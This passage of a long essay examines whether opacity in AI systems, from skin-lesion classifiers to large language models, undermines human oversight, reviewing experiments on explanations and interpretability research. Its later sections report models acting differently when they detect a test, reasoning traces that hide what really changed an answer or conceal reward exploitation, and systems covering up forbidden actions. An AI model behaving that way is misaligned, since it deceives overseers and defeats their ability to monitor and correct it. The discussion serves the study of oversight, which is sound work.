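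But she does lose 185 chances to learn something. Lim and colleagues describe a nurse who suspects that a patient struggling to breathe is going into cardiac arrest, but can't say why. A transparent model predicts the same thing and highlights the patient's breathing pattern, so she knows what to look for next time. Lessons like this could make people better overseers over the years, whereas someone who merely defers may lose the skill she had. A single test of two equally accurate classifiers would not detect this difference.

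Some explanations would teach a doctor nothing. Lim and colleagues discuss a model that recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy largely because the patient plays badminton. They reply that developers should design explanations doctors can use, and that doctors need training in using them. That is sensible, but it means doctors can learn from transparency only when the model's reasons make medical sense.

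Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, compare the network with a colleague. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they see that they need more tests. A doctor cannot persuade a network or learn its reasons, so the disagreement is "not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". She then has to justify either following advice she can't confirm or rejecting advice she can't refute. Kempt and Nagel imagine a colleague with an excellent record whose diagnosis conflicts with the doctor's and who dies before anyone can discuss it. They think the doctor should not simply adopt the colleague's view.

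Their solution is a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor must ask another doctor if the system contradicts her but need do nothing more if it agrees. Their paper *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) warns that the order matters, because a doctor who sees the machine's diagnosis first could fit her own to it.

The rule can raise accuracy in the skin clinic without anyone explaining the network's outputs. Suppose the second doctor is also right 85% of the time, makes independent errors and has the deciding vote. The clinic then overrides the network only when both doctors disagree with it. Both are right in 72.25% of the cases the network gets wrong, and both are wrong in 2.25% of the cases it gets right. The ratio of these rates is about 32, well above the required 19, and accuracy rises from 95% to about 96.5%. The true gain would be smaller because real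 doctors tend to find the same moles difficult. If they always made the same mistakes, the rule would reduce accuracy to 85%.

The rule also does not cover errors that the doctor and the network share, which would occur in seven or eight of the same 1,000 cases. In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand argue that the burden of proof is the same whether the two agree or disagree, and Pozzi and colleagues criticise the assumption that agreement poses no problem.

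Pozzi and colleagues also think that treating either the doctor or the system as the authority can waste information the other has. In their example, a 75-year-old with a history of bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. An imaginary system recommends a full dose of blood thinners because that worked best for similar patients. The doctor would rather watch and wait, since the patient is stable and has told her about bad experiences with these drugs. A second opinion might take too long. She could instead choose a short course of treatment as a compromise between the two plans. Such a compromise is possible because treatment decisions, unlike the outputs in the formula, often have more than two answers. She can find it without an explanation from the system, although it would help her to know whether the system had already taken the earlier bleeding into account.

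### Blame for a mistake nobody could see

Suppose the doctor signs a form approving the network's classification of a mole as harmless, and the mole turns out to be a melanoma. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for something when she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. If the doctor examined the mole properly and saw nothing suspicious, she lacked epistemic access to the error, so it would be unfair to blame her for missing it even though she signed the form.

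Some writers still want to hold the doctor responsible. Kempt and Nagel argue that she must make her own diagnosis however accurate the system is, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a mistake. But wanting someone to blame doesn't show that the doctor deserves blame. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors are accountable for their use of MRI scanners even though they don't fully understand how the scanners work. The comparison only partly holds, because a scanner produces an image that the doctor can interpret herself, while the network gives her a conclusion.

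Blaming the doctor for how she used the network is easier to justify. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares people who use opaque systems to dog handlers. A handler can't say what the dog smelled, but she chose to bring it, should know when it is unreliable, and must answer for letting it off the lead. The doctor would be at fault if she relied on the network for a transplant patient after reading that it had missed many melanomas in such patients, or if she approved its output without looking at the mole. If she were using the readable scoring rule, she could also be at fault for overlooking a wrongly scored border. Opacity therefore reduces what an overseer can fairly be held responsible for, and leaves more responsibility with the people who chose the system and designed her job.

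Those people also influence how she uses her power to override. If the hospital investigates every override but no approvals, she has a reason to approve outputs she doubts. If it punishes only missed cancers, she has a reason to order biopsies for almost everyone. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* warns that oversight may remain an illusion of control, and a hospital could easily create that illusion by giving a doctor ten seconds for each photograph and no chance to see the patient. She could still override the system, but the hospital would deserve most of the blame if she missed a melanoma.

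## Do explanations help people catch an AI system's errors?

If opacity weakens oversight, people who can see how a system reached its outputs should override more of the wrong ones, fewer of the correct ones, or both. Researchers have tested this in many experiments, often with disappointing results. Many of the experiments report a single accuracy figure, which can rise even when people catch fewer errors, so it matters whether the change came from how often people overrode wrong outputs or how often they overrode correct ones.

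### A formula in plain view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes a test similar to the case of the two skin-lesion classifiers. In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats in New York. Most had help from a model that added up fixed amounts for a flat's features, including $350,000 for each bathroom. Some saw these amounts as well as the predicted price, and others saw only the price. The predictions were the same either way, so only the opacity differed.

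People who saw a short version of the formula, with two features, were better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people given an opaque model with eight features. The researchers then showed everyone an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. Price estimates don't give a strict hit rate, but a smaller correction is the equivalent of catching fewer errors. The result held up in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

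Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment they added a note pointing out unusual flats, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those then shown a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those shown one in the earlier experiments. A clinic with a readable scoring rule might therefore do well to ask the doctor for her opinion before showing her the score. But it could do the same with an opaque network, and could also warn her about unusual moles.

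This is strong evidence against the assumption that readability automatically helps, because the formula was the model itself and so was necessarily accurate. It is weaker evidence about doctors, because the participants were members of the public who had practised on ten flats, and the clearest result depends on one unusual flat.

### More agreement without better judgment

An explanation might simply make people more willing to accept a system's outputs. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and an overseer overrides 30% of its outputs at random, so her hit rate (the share of errors she overrides) and her false alarm rate (the share of correct outputs she overrides) are both 30%. The final accuracy is 66%. If an explanation leads her to override only 10%, still at random, accuracy rises to 82%. A researcher could truthfully report that the explanation improved accuracy by 16 points,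 even though the overseer now catches a third as many errors.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies in which explanations helped fitted this pattern. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people helped by the AI about 75%. Explanations had moved people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI was still more accurate on its own.

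Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a written argument. On beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words scored 88%.

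Explanations had two opposite effects that the similar totals don't show. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so both the hit rate and the false alarm rate fell. On book reviews, explanations seemed to help people when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned to rely on the AI less.

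Some studies cannot test whether explanations help people catch an AI system's errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. It could show that explanations reduced false alarms, but participants had no errors to catch.

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference to this. That average is weak evidence about any particular kind of explanation, but it is a good reason to doubt that explanations help in general.

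### Automation bias

A doctor can also miss an error because she never looks for one. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. It differs from opacity, which limits what a person *can* know about a system. A nurse who understands the scoring rule perfectly still shows automation bias if she accepts a score of three points without looking at the mole. A doctor who cannot explain the network can avoid this bias by carefully examining every mole before she checks the output.

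An explanation can make an AI system less opaque without reducing automation bias. It might even worsen that bias by giving a tired doctor another reason to stop checking the system's output. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Vered and colleagues in which post hoc explanations sometimes made automation bias worse.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations could help clinicians avoid being misled by a biased model. The study asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to read written cases with chest X-rays and say why the patients were struggling to breathe. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. Each then saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat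 maps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model.

The standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. This last difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the results are compatible with heat maps causing anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heat maps may have helped a little, but they clearly did not restore the accuracy clinicians had without AI.

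The heat maps contained visible clues to the model's errors. One bias led the model to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios that the heat maps highlighted body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). Michigan Engineering described a case in which the heat map highlighted areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

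Automation bias may explain part of this, but clinicians also had to infer a lot from the heat maps. A coloured patch over body fat doesn't show that the model diagnoses heart failure in everyone who is overweight. Excess weight is a real risk factor for heart failure, so a doctor who noticed the patch could have thought it made sense.

### How a post hoc explanation is made

One common method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), fits a simple linear equation to a complex model's behaviour around a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits the equation to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Features with large coefficients become the explanation.

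The result depends on how much the program changes the input. The unit described earlier outputs 3*a* − 2*b* if that is positive and zero otherwise, so when *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, the output is zero. If the program raises *a* to 1.2, the output stays at zero, and *a* seems to have no effect. If it raises *a* to 2 instead, the output rises to 2, and each increase of 1 in *a* seems to add 2. Each explanation matches the outputs the program compared, but neither describes the unit correctly, because increasing *a* adds nothing until 3*a* exceeds 2*b* and then adds 3 for each further increase of 1.

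A program can make a heat map by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, then colouring the pixels with the largest effect. If the map highlights the edge of a mole, the network may have responded to a ragged border or to a pen mark beside it. Hatherley and colleagues quote Rudin's complaint that such maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking". They also cite a study by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models.

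### Fool's gold or a useful approximation?

Rudin concludes that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also criticised explanation methods in a 2021 article on the "false hope" of explainable AI in health care. According to Hatherley and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues object, among other things, that even an accurate account of how a model reached its output does not show that the output is right.

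Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call post hoc explanations "fool's gold". Several explanations can fit the same output, so people cannot safely plan around any one of them. They are also not sincere, because they may not give the factors that produced the output. And because another program constructs them afterwards, they cannot support praise or blame, which depend on why someone really acted. Babic and Cohen would rather have regulators face the drawbacks of interpretable models than pretend that post hoc explanations avoid them.

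Hatherley and colleagues illustrate insincerity with a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal because there is no money for it, when his real reason is that he fears for his own position. The lack of money may be a good reason, but finding the money would not change his mind. An insincere explanation could similarly mislead an overseer. If the network flagged a mole because of a pen mark but the explanation mentions a ragged border, the doctor may see that the border is ragged and wrongly conclude that the network is working properly.

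Hatherley and colleagues compare post hoc explanations to the imperfect accounts human experts give of their own judgments. They argue that these explanations, though approximate, can help doctors predict what a model will do, justify their decisions and make more accurate diagnoses. They suggest that developers could reduce automation bias by making doctors wait thirty seconds before seeing the AI's recommendation.

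Being able to predict a model's outputs doesn't necessarily help people oversee it. In the flat-pricing experiment, people who saw the short formula predicted the model's outputs best, but seeing a formula made people worse at correcting the model's biggest mistake.

The claim about accuracy has better support. Hatherley and colleagues rely on two experiments by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, which tested professionals on realistic work. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards with help from an AI quality score. One group saw only the score, and the other also saw a heat map of suspected defects. Heat maps raised the hit rate from 86.4% to 96.9% and cut the false alarm rate from 6.5% to 1.4%.

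The heat maps greatly improved both rates, enough to turn the workers' oversight from harmful to helpful. The AI alone classified about 195 of the 200 boards correctly, so workers could improve on it only if their hit rate was more than 39 times their false alarm rate. The ratio was about 13 without heat maps and 69 with them.

In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps reduced their false alarm rate from 27.6% to 17.9%, but their hit rate also fell, from 57.7% to 50.8%. Hatherley and colleagues quote Senoner and colleagues' summary that experts with explanations were "more likely to overrule them when they were wrong", which was true of the factory workers but not the radiologists.

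The fall in the hit rate is weak evidence of harm, since the AI seems to have been wrong about only five of the X-rays. Radiologists in both groups found about 90% of the images with lesions, whereas the AI alone found 71%. The heat maps mainly stopped them from seeing lesions that weren't there. That spares patients unnecessary scans, but it isn't better detection of the AI's errors.

Other medical evidence is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that explanations helped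 clinicians rely on AI appropriately in some studies, but it also found reports of over-reliance when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

### Explanations in words

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which most people find easier to read than a heat map. Many also produce a *reasoning trace*, a long text that the model generates before its answer. The trace may not be a record of how the model reached the answer, though readers naturally take it for one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites work showing that models can reach correct answers after traces that make no sense to a reader. The paper adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries of the traces.

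Three experiments compared AI answers with and without explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) asked 308 Americans yes-or-no questions about obscure facts and gave them answers that were right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. Palod and colleagues gave 125 high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers, half of which were wrong. The graduates knew some science but generally not enough to solve the problems themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 people LSAT questions and an AI that was right 60% of the time.

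| Experiment | What people saw with the answer | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| | Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| | Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| | Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 47% | 39% |
| | Reasoning trace | 45% | 24% |
| | Summary of the trace | 48% | 35% |
| | Argument for the answer | 42% | 25% |
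| | Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Nothing | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| | AI-written explanation | 47.5% | 10.8% |
| | Expert-written explanation | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| | Probability of each option | 35.0% | 45.0% |

The hit rates from Cohen and colleagues count only cases in which people rejected a wrong answer and also chose the right one, so people may have rejected more wrong answers than the table shows.

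In the first two experiments, an explanation that simply supported the answer lowered both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, because people agreed with the AI more whether or not it was right. Sources worked better, because they raised the hit rate and lowered the false alarm rate. Some explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People rejected 30.3% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent.

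Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their data, people who saw a reasoning trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people who saw both sides, and up from 53.8% with no explanation. The trace group accepted more correct answers than the group that saw both sides, but caught fewer errors. Arguments on both sides are therefore preferable if accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake, but traces could do better when most answers are right. With only 25 people in each group, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

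The LSAT result is the most encouraging. The AI-written explanations greatly improved both rates. People who read them got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 48.5% for people who saw only its answers. The expert explanations, from Bansal and colleagues' earlier study, helped much less. Recent language models may therefore write more useful explanations than those in the older experiments. But each group had only 20 people, and even the best group corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

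Cohen and colleagues did not find the same benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people got 37.0% of the puzzles right on their own and 49.8% right after seeing the AI's answer. Also seeing an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

More detail can also push an overseer towards rejection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied language models that checked other AI systems' work, with 4,551 judgments in all. It reports that elaborate accounts of the procedure did not make these models miss more errors but made some of them reject correct work. Because the overseers were not people, the result does not show how a doctor would react.

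### Answers that are quick to check

Explanations seem to help most when they make an answer easy to check. Suppose a program reports that 8,633 is not a prime number. If it explains that 8,633 is 89 × 97, the reader can check the answer with one multiplication, although finding the factors herself might have taken several minutes. An explanation that numbers of this kind usually have factors would give her almost no help in judging whether the answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help people and AI together outperform both working alone, mainly because they rarely make this kind of checking possible.

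This would explain much of the difference between the experiments. A heat map on a circuit board shows the worker where a component may be missing, and she can see whether it is there. A reader can compare a written argument about an LSAT question with the passage in front of her. But when a heat map highlights a shadow on a patient's lung, the radiologist still has to decide whether it is a lesion, which was already the hard part.

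People also may not make the effort to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources probably don't explain the whole difference.

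An explanation of this kind can help without making the system any less opaque. For example, a neural network might classify 8,633 as not prime using a pattern nobody understands, and a separate program might then find the factors. The reader could be certain that the answer was right without knowing why the network gave it. The factory workers' success is therefore poor evidence that opacity was their problem. They may have benefited from knowing where to look, as they would have if a colleague had pointed at the board.

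### Would real understanding do better?

Studies in which explanations failed to help are not decisive either, because a bad explanation leaves most of the opacity in place. Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians who saw heat maps with clinicians who saw no explanation. No group was told in plain words that the model diagnosed heart failure in overweight people. Such a warning might have worked much better, which would mean that the problem was with heat maps rather than with understanding the model.

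This objection doesn't apply to the readable formula for pricing flats, but the people who used it had little time to become familiar with it. A nurse who had applied the skin clinic's scoring rule for a year might recognise at once the kind of mole it gets wrong. To test this, researchers could train two groups of clinicians for several months on the same system outputs, show only one group the rule behind them, and count how many wrong and how many correct outputs each group overrode.

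Even that experiment would measure only one use of understanding, catching errors in individual cases. The researchers who read the pneumonia model did not need to judge individual cases to find a fault that affected every patient with asthma.

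## What changes when the developers cannot explain the model either?

Even the developers of a large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, cannot read it the way researchers read the pneumonia model. The skin clinic's network was unreadable too, but it did one task, and the clinic could compare its answers with biopsy results. A general-purpose model might summarise a patient's records, suggest a treatment and rewrite the clinic's booking software. A good record at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others, so doctors and patients have less to rely on when the developers cannot explain the model's answers.

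### What the developers know

Developers know how they trained the model, first to predict the next piece of text and then, through rewards, to give good answers. They also know how it scores on many tests.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer Anthropic, compares developing AI models to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but cannot predict the plant's exact shape or easily explain it afterwards. Amodei writes that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Anthropic's researchers write of such models on the front page of their *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

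Guest and colleagues suspect that talk of mystery helps to sell AI, and Amodei does have a commercial interest, since Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from its research on the problem. But Amodei also complains that opacity keeps AI out of some businesses, such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. A company that only wanted customers would have little reason to publicize this limitation.

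Developers therefore rely heavily on watching what a model does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It also discusses the limits of each method, including the possibility that a model behaves differently when it can detect a test.

### Tracing one answer

Interpretability researchers try to work out from a model's internal numbers how it produces its outputs. They cannot look up what each unit does, because most units respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a model represents jazz by activating unit A, Texas by activating unit B, and hesitation by activating both at half strength. Someone who watched only unit A would see it respond to both jazz and hesitation, and could not make sense of it. Combining units this way lets a model represent more concepts than it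 has units, which researchers call *superposition*.

Around 2023 researchers began to separate these concepts in language models with the sparse autoencoder, a technique from signal processing. They use it to find combinations of units, called features, that each tend to mean one thing. They can then trace how one feature activates another. Amodei gives the example of the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with the feature for "capital" activates one for Austin. The model apparently worked out which state the question was about instead of just repeating a memorised answer.

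A feature's name is only an interpretation, and another AI system often supplies it. Researchers can check the name by making the feature stronger or weaker. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

This is the kind of explanation that was missing for the skin network, but researchers have very few like it. Amodei reported that researchers had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If Claude 3 Sonnet contained a billion, they had found about 3% of them. Amodei expected there to be millions of paths between features, but researchers had traced only a small number, by hand. A doctor who asks why a model recommended surgery needs an explanation of a far more complicated answer than "Austin".

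In 2025 Amodei nonetheless bet that researchers would have something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Even if the company meets that target, detecting problems is a long way from explaining any answer on request, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing what caused it.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how neural networks work. By the end of 2026, it was concentrating on research that could help with safety immediately or within about eighteen months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It was disappointed with progress on the more ambitious programme, and found that most existing techniques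 worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act in complex environments.

Two of the best-placed teams in the world have stopped making full understanding their main goal, and their companies continue to release models. Neither team's announcement shows that full understanding is impossible. Anthropic's team changed its goal partly because investigators want to know what led Claude and other systems to attack real computer systems and try to cover up forbidden actions.

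### What a model leaves unwritten

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the newer tools, which translates a model's internal numbers directly into English. One copy of the model learns to describe a set of these numbers in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have captured a lot of what was in the numbers.

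The researchers used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases in which the model was apparently treating a situation as a test, although it had written nothing to suggest this. The researchers needed to confirm their findings by other methods, and did so, because the tool's training rewards a good reconstruction and does not directly reward a truthful description. Durán and Jongsma's objection to post hoc explanations also applies, since the program that writes the descriptions is itself an opaque language model.

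The discovery makes it harder to compare an opaque model with a readable one that performs equally well. Suppose both give safe advice in 990 of 1,000 test conversations. If the opaque model behaves better when it detects a test, the two are not equally safe in actual use, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference. This example supports only the modest claim that opacity hides other harms.

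### Reasons that may not be the real ones

A doctor who reads a model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before its answer, may feel that she has the explanation she lacked. Sometimes the model does use the trace to reach its answer, as when it writes down a subtotal and uses it in the next line of a sum. At other times the answer may already be fixed before the model writes the trace, and the text only makes it look reasoned. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) includes whether a trace contributed to the answer among the questions that overseers would ideally be able to ask about a model.

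Researchers can test a trace by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the trace acknowledges it. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign of honesty.

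Those two models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. A hint changed 10,276 of the models' 41,832 answers. In these cases, the rate at which the trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

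The exact figures depend on the classification method. Young found in earlier work that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. That difference is large enough to make the ranking of similar models uncertain, but too small to explain the gap between 40% and 90%.

The models acknowledged hints that invited them to flatter someone 53.9% of the time, less often than most other hints. This is worrying for a doctor who wants a second opinion. Suppose she tells a model that she suspects melanoma, and it agrees, citing the mole's ragged border. If it agreed because she had mentioned melanoma, it has only repeated her opinion with a reason attached. The reason may be a good one, which makes the problem harder to notice.

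Patients and doctors often see only the final answer, which omits more than the reasoning trace does. Young's keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A keyword search can't establish that, because a trace can mention a hint without attributing the answer to it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap and cites research on models' internal activity in which some models settled on an answer early but kept generating reasoning.

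Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that traces may be very informative for monitoring even when they don't match a model's internal computation. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a task, an overseer can stop it without a full account of why. But the overseer learns much less from a trace with nothing suspicious in it. When Chen and colleagues studied models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward, the traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

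Traces may also be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the traces of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The traces therefore reveal less about the models that people most want to check, which gives researchers more reason to examine those models' internals.

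### Secrecy would survive full understanding

People who complain that nobody knows what is happening inside AI companies often mean something other than complexity. In 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic supplied data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let METR interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

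Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions covered the analysis of what might slow progress down. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not hand over the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

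Anthropic could give the committee the missing pages tomorrow, and a breakthrough in interpretability would not help the committee. The company may have a good reason to withhold them, since releasing them could speed up progress elsewhere and that could be dangerous, but it has to defend that choice. Nobody chose the model's complexity in the same way. Müller thinks that worries about democratic legitimacy may be more urgent when even the experts don't know the reasons, because nobody can easily fix that. But secrecy leaves the public just as ignorant, and makes it clearer whom to hold responsible.

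The public gained something from METR's access, because METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and saw a private version of the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This arrangement resembles Lazar's suggestion that representatives could receive explanations in confidence, except that METR was not elected and Anthropic turned down the elected representatives.

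Full disclosure would not have settled everything either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about it.

Other companies are secretive too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers of large models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Its December 2025 edition covers 13 companies, and Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) gives their average score as 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's. That edition made several indicators stricter and added companies not scored before, including DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall may overstate how much more secretive the industry has become. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) places five leading developers in the middle of the ranking, and suggests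 that big companies want to avoid a very bad ranking but have little incentive to be highly open.

A company could score 100 and still be unable to explain why its model recommended surgery. Young's tests included two OLMo models, whose developer publishes their data, code and weights. Even with these available, Young had to plant hints to find out whether the models' reasoning left things out.

If researchers came to understand a model completely, secrecy could matter more than it does now. Today Anthropic can't tell a patient why Claude gave her a certain answer. If a company could explain its model, the explanation would be worth keeping from competitors, so the company might withhold it from patients too.

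### Too fast to stop and too much to read

Many people now give whole tasks to AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. RC Trust's *What happens to human oversight when AI Acts more and more Independently?*, a November 2026 article from a German research centre, describes agents that work so quickly and produce so much that people struggle to check the results or intervene in time. The article introduces a doctoral project on how fatigue, time pressure and excessive trust affect people who oversee agents. It has no measurements yet, but some arithmetic shows why understanding the model would solve only part of the problem.

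Speed is the simpler case. Suppose an agent cancels a prescription within a second of finding an apparent duplicate, and a pharmacist needs two minutes to see that the doctor meant the patient to take both drugs. A perfect explanation would help her reverse the cancellation, but it would come too late to prevent it. She lacks what Sterz and colleagues call causal power when she needs it. The hospital could give her that power by making the agent wait for her approval, even if nobody could explain how the agent finds duplicates. If there were 500 cancellations a day, however, she would need almost 17 hours to review them.

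Understanding an agent helps more when the problem is the volume of its work. Suppose an agent writes to 30,000 patients about whether they need a skin check. A doctor would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, to read every letter at two minutes each. If she knows the agent follows a simple rule, such as inviting everyone over sixty who has had no check for two years, she can approve the rule in a minute and leave most of the letters unread. If the agent is opaque, she has no rule to approve, and each letter might be wrong for a different reason.

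But even the readable rule will send wrong letters when the records are wrong, for example because a patient had her check at another hospital. Suppose this affects 1% of patients. If the doctor spends 20 hours reading 600 of the letters and checking the facts, she can expect to find about six mistakes. She will then know roughly how common mistakes are, and may decide to stop the whole mailing, but she won't know which of the remaining 29,400 letters contain the other 294, and attaching a page of reasons to every letter would only give her more to read.

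Some proposed remedies therefore address the speed of AI systems rather than their opacity. White's letter mentions that Amodei has called for a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, so that people stay involved in their development. Such a limit would make sense even if every model were as readable as the clinic's four-line rule, because people would still need time to read each one.

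## Does opacity lower public trust, and should it?

The patients who get the agent's 30,000 letters have to decide whether to act on them, and most will know nothing about the agent except that it is an AI. Researchers can measure whether similar people trust AI and whether opacity lowers their trust. But high trust is not good in itself, because people can trust a system that misses half of all melanomas.

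### A gloomy public

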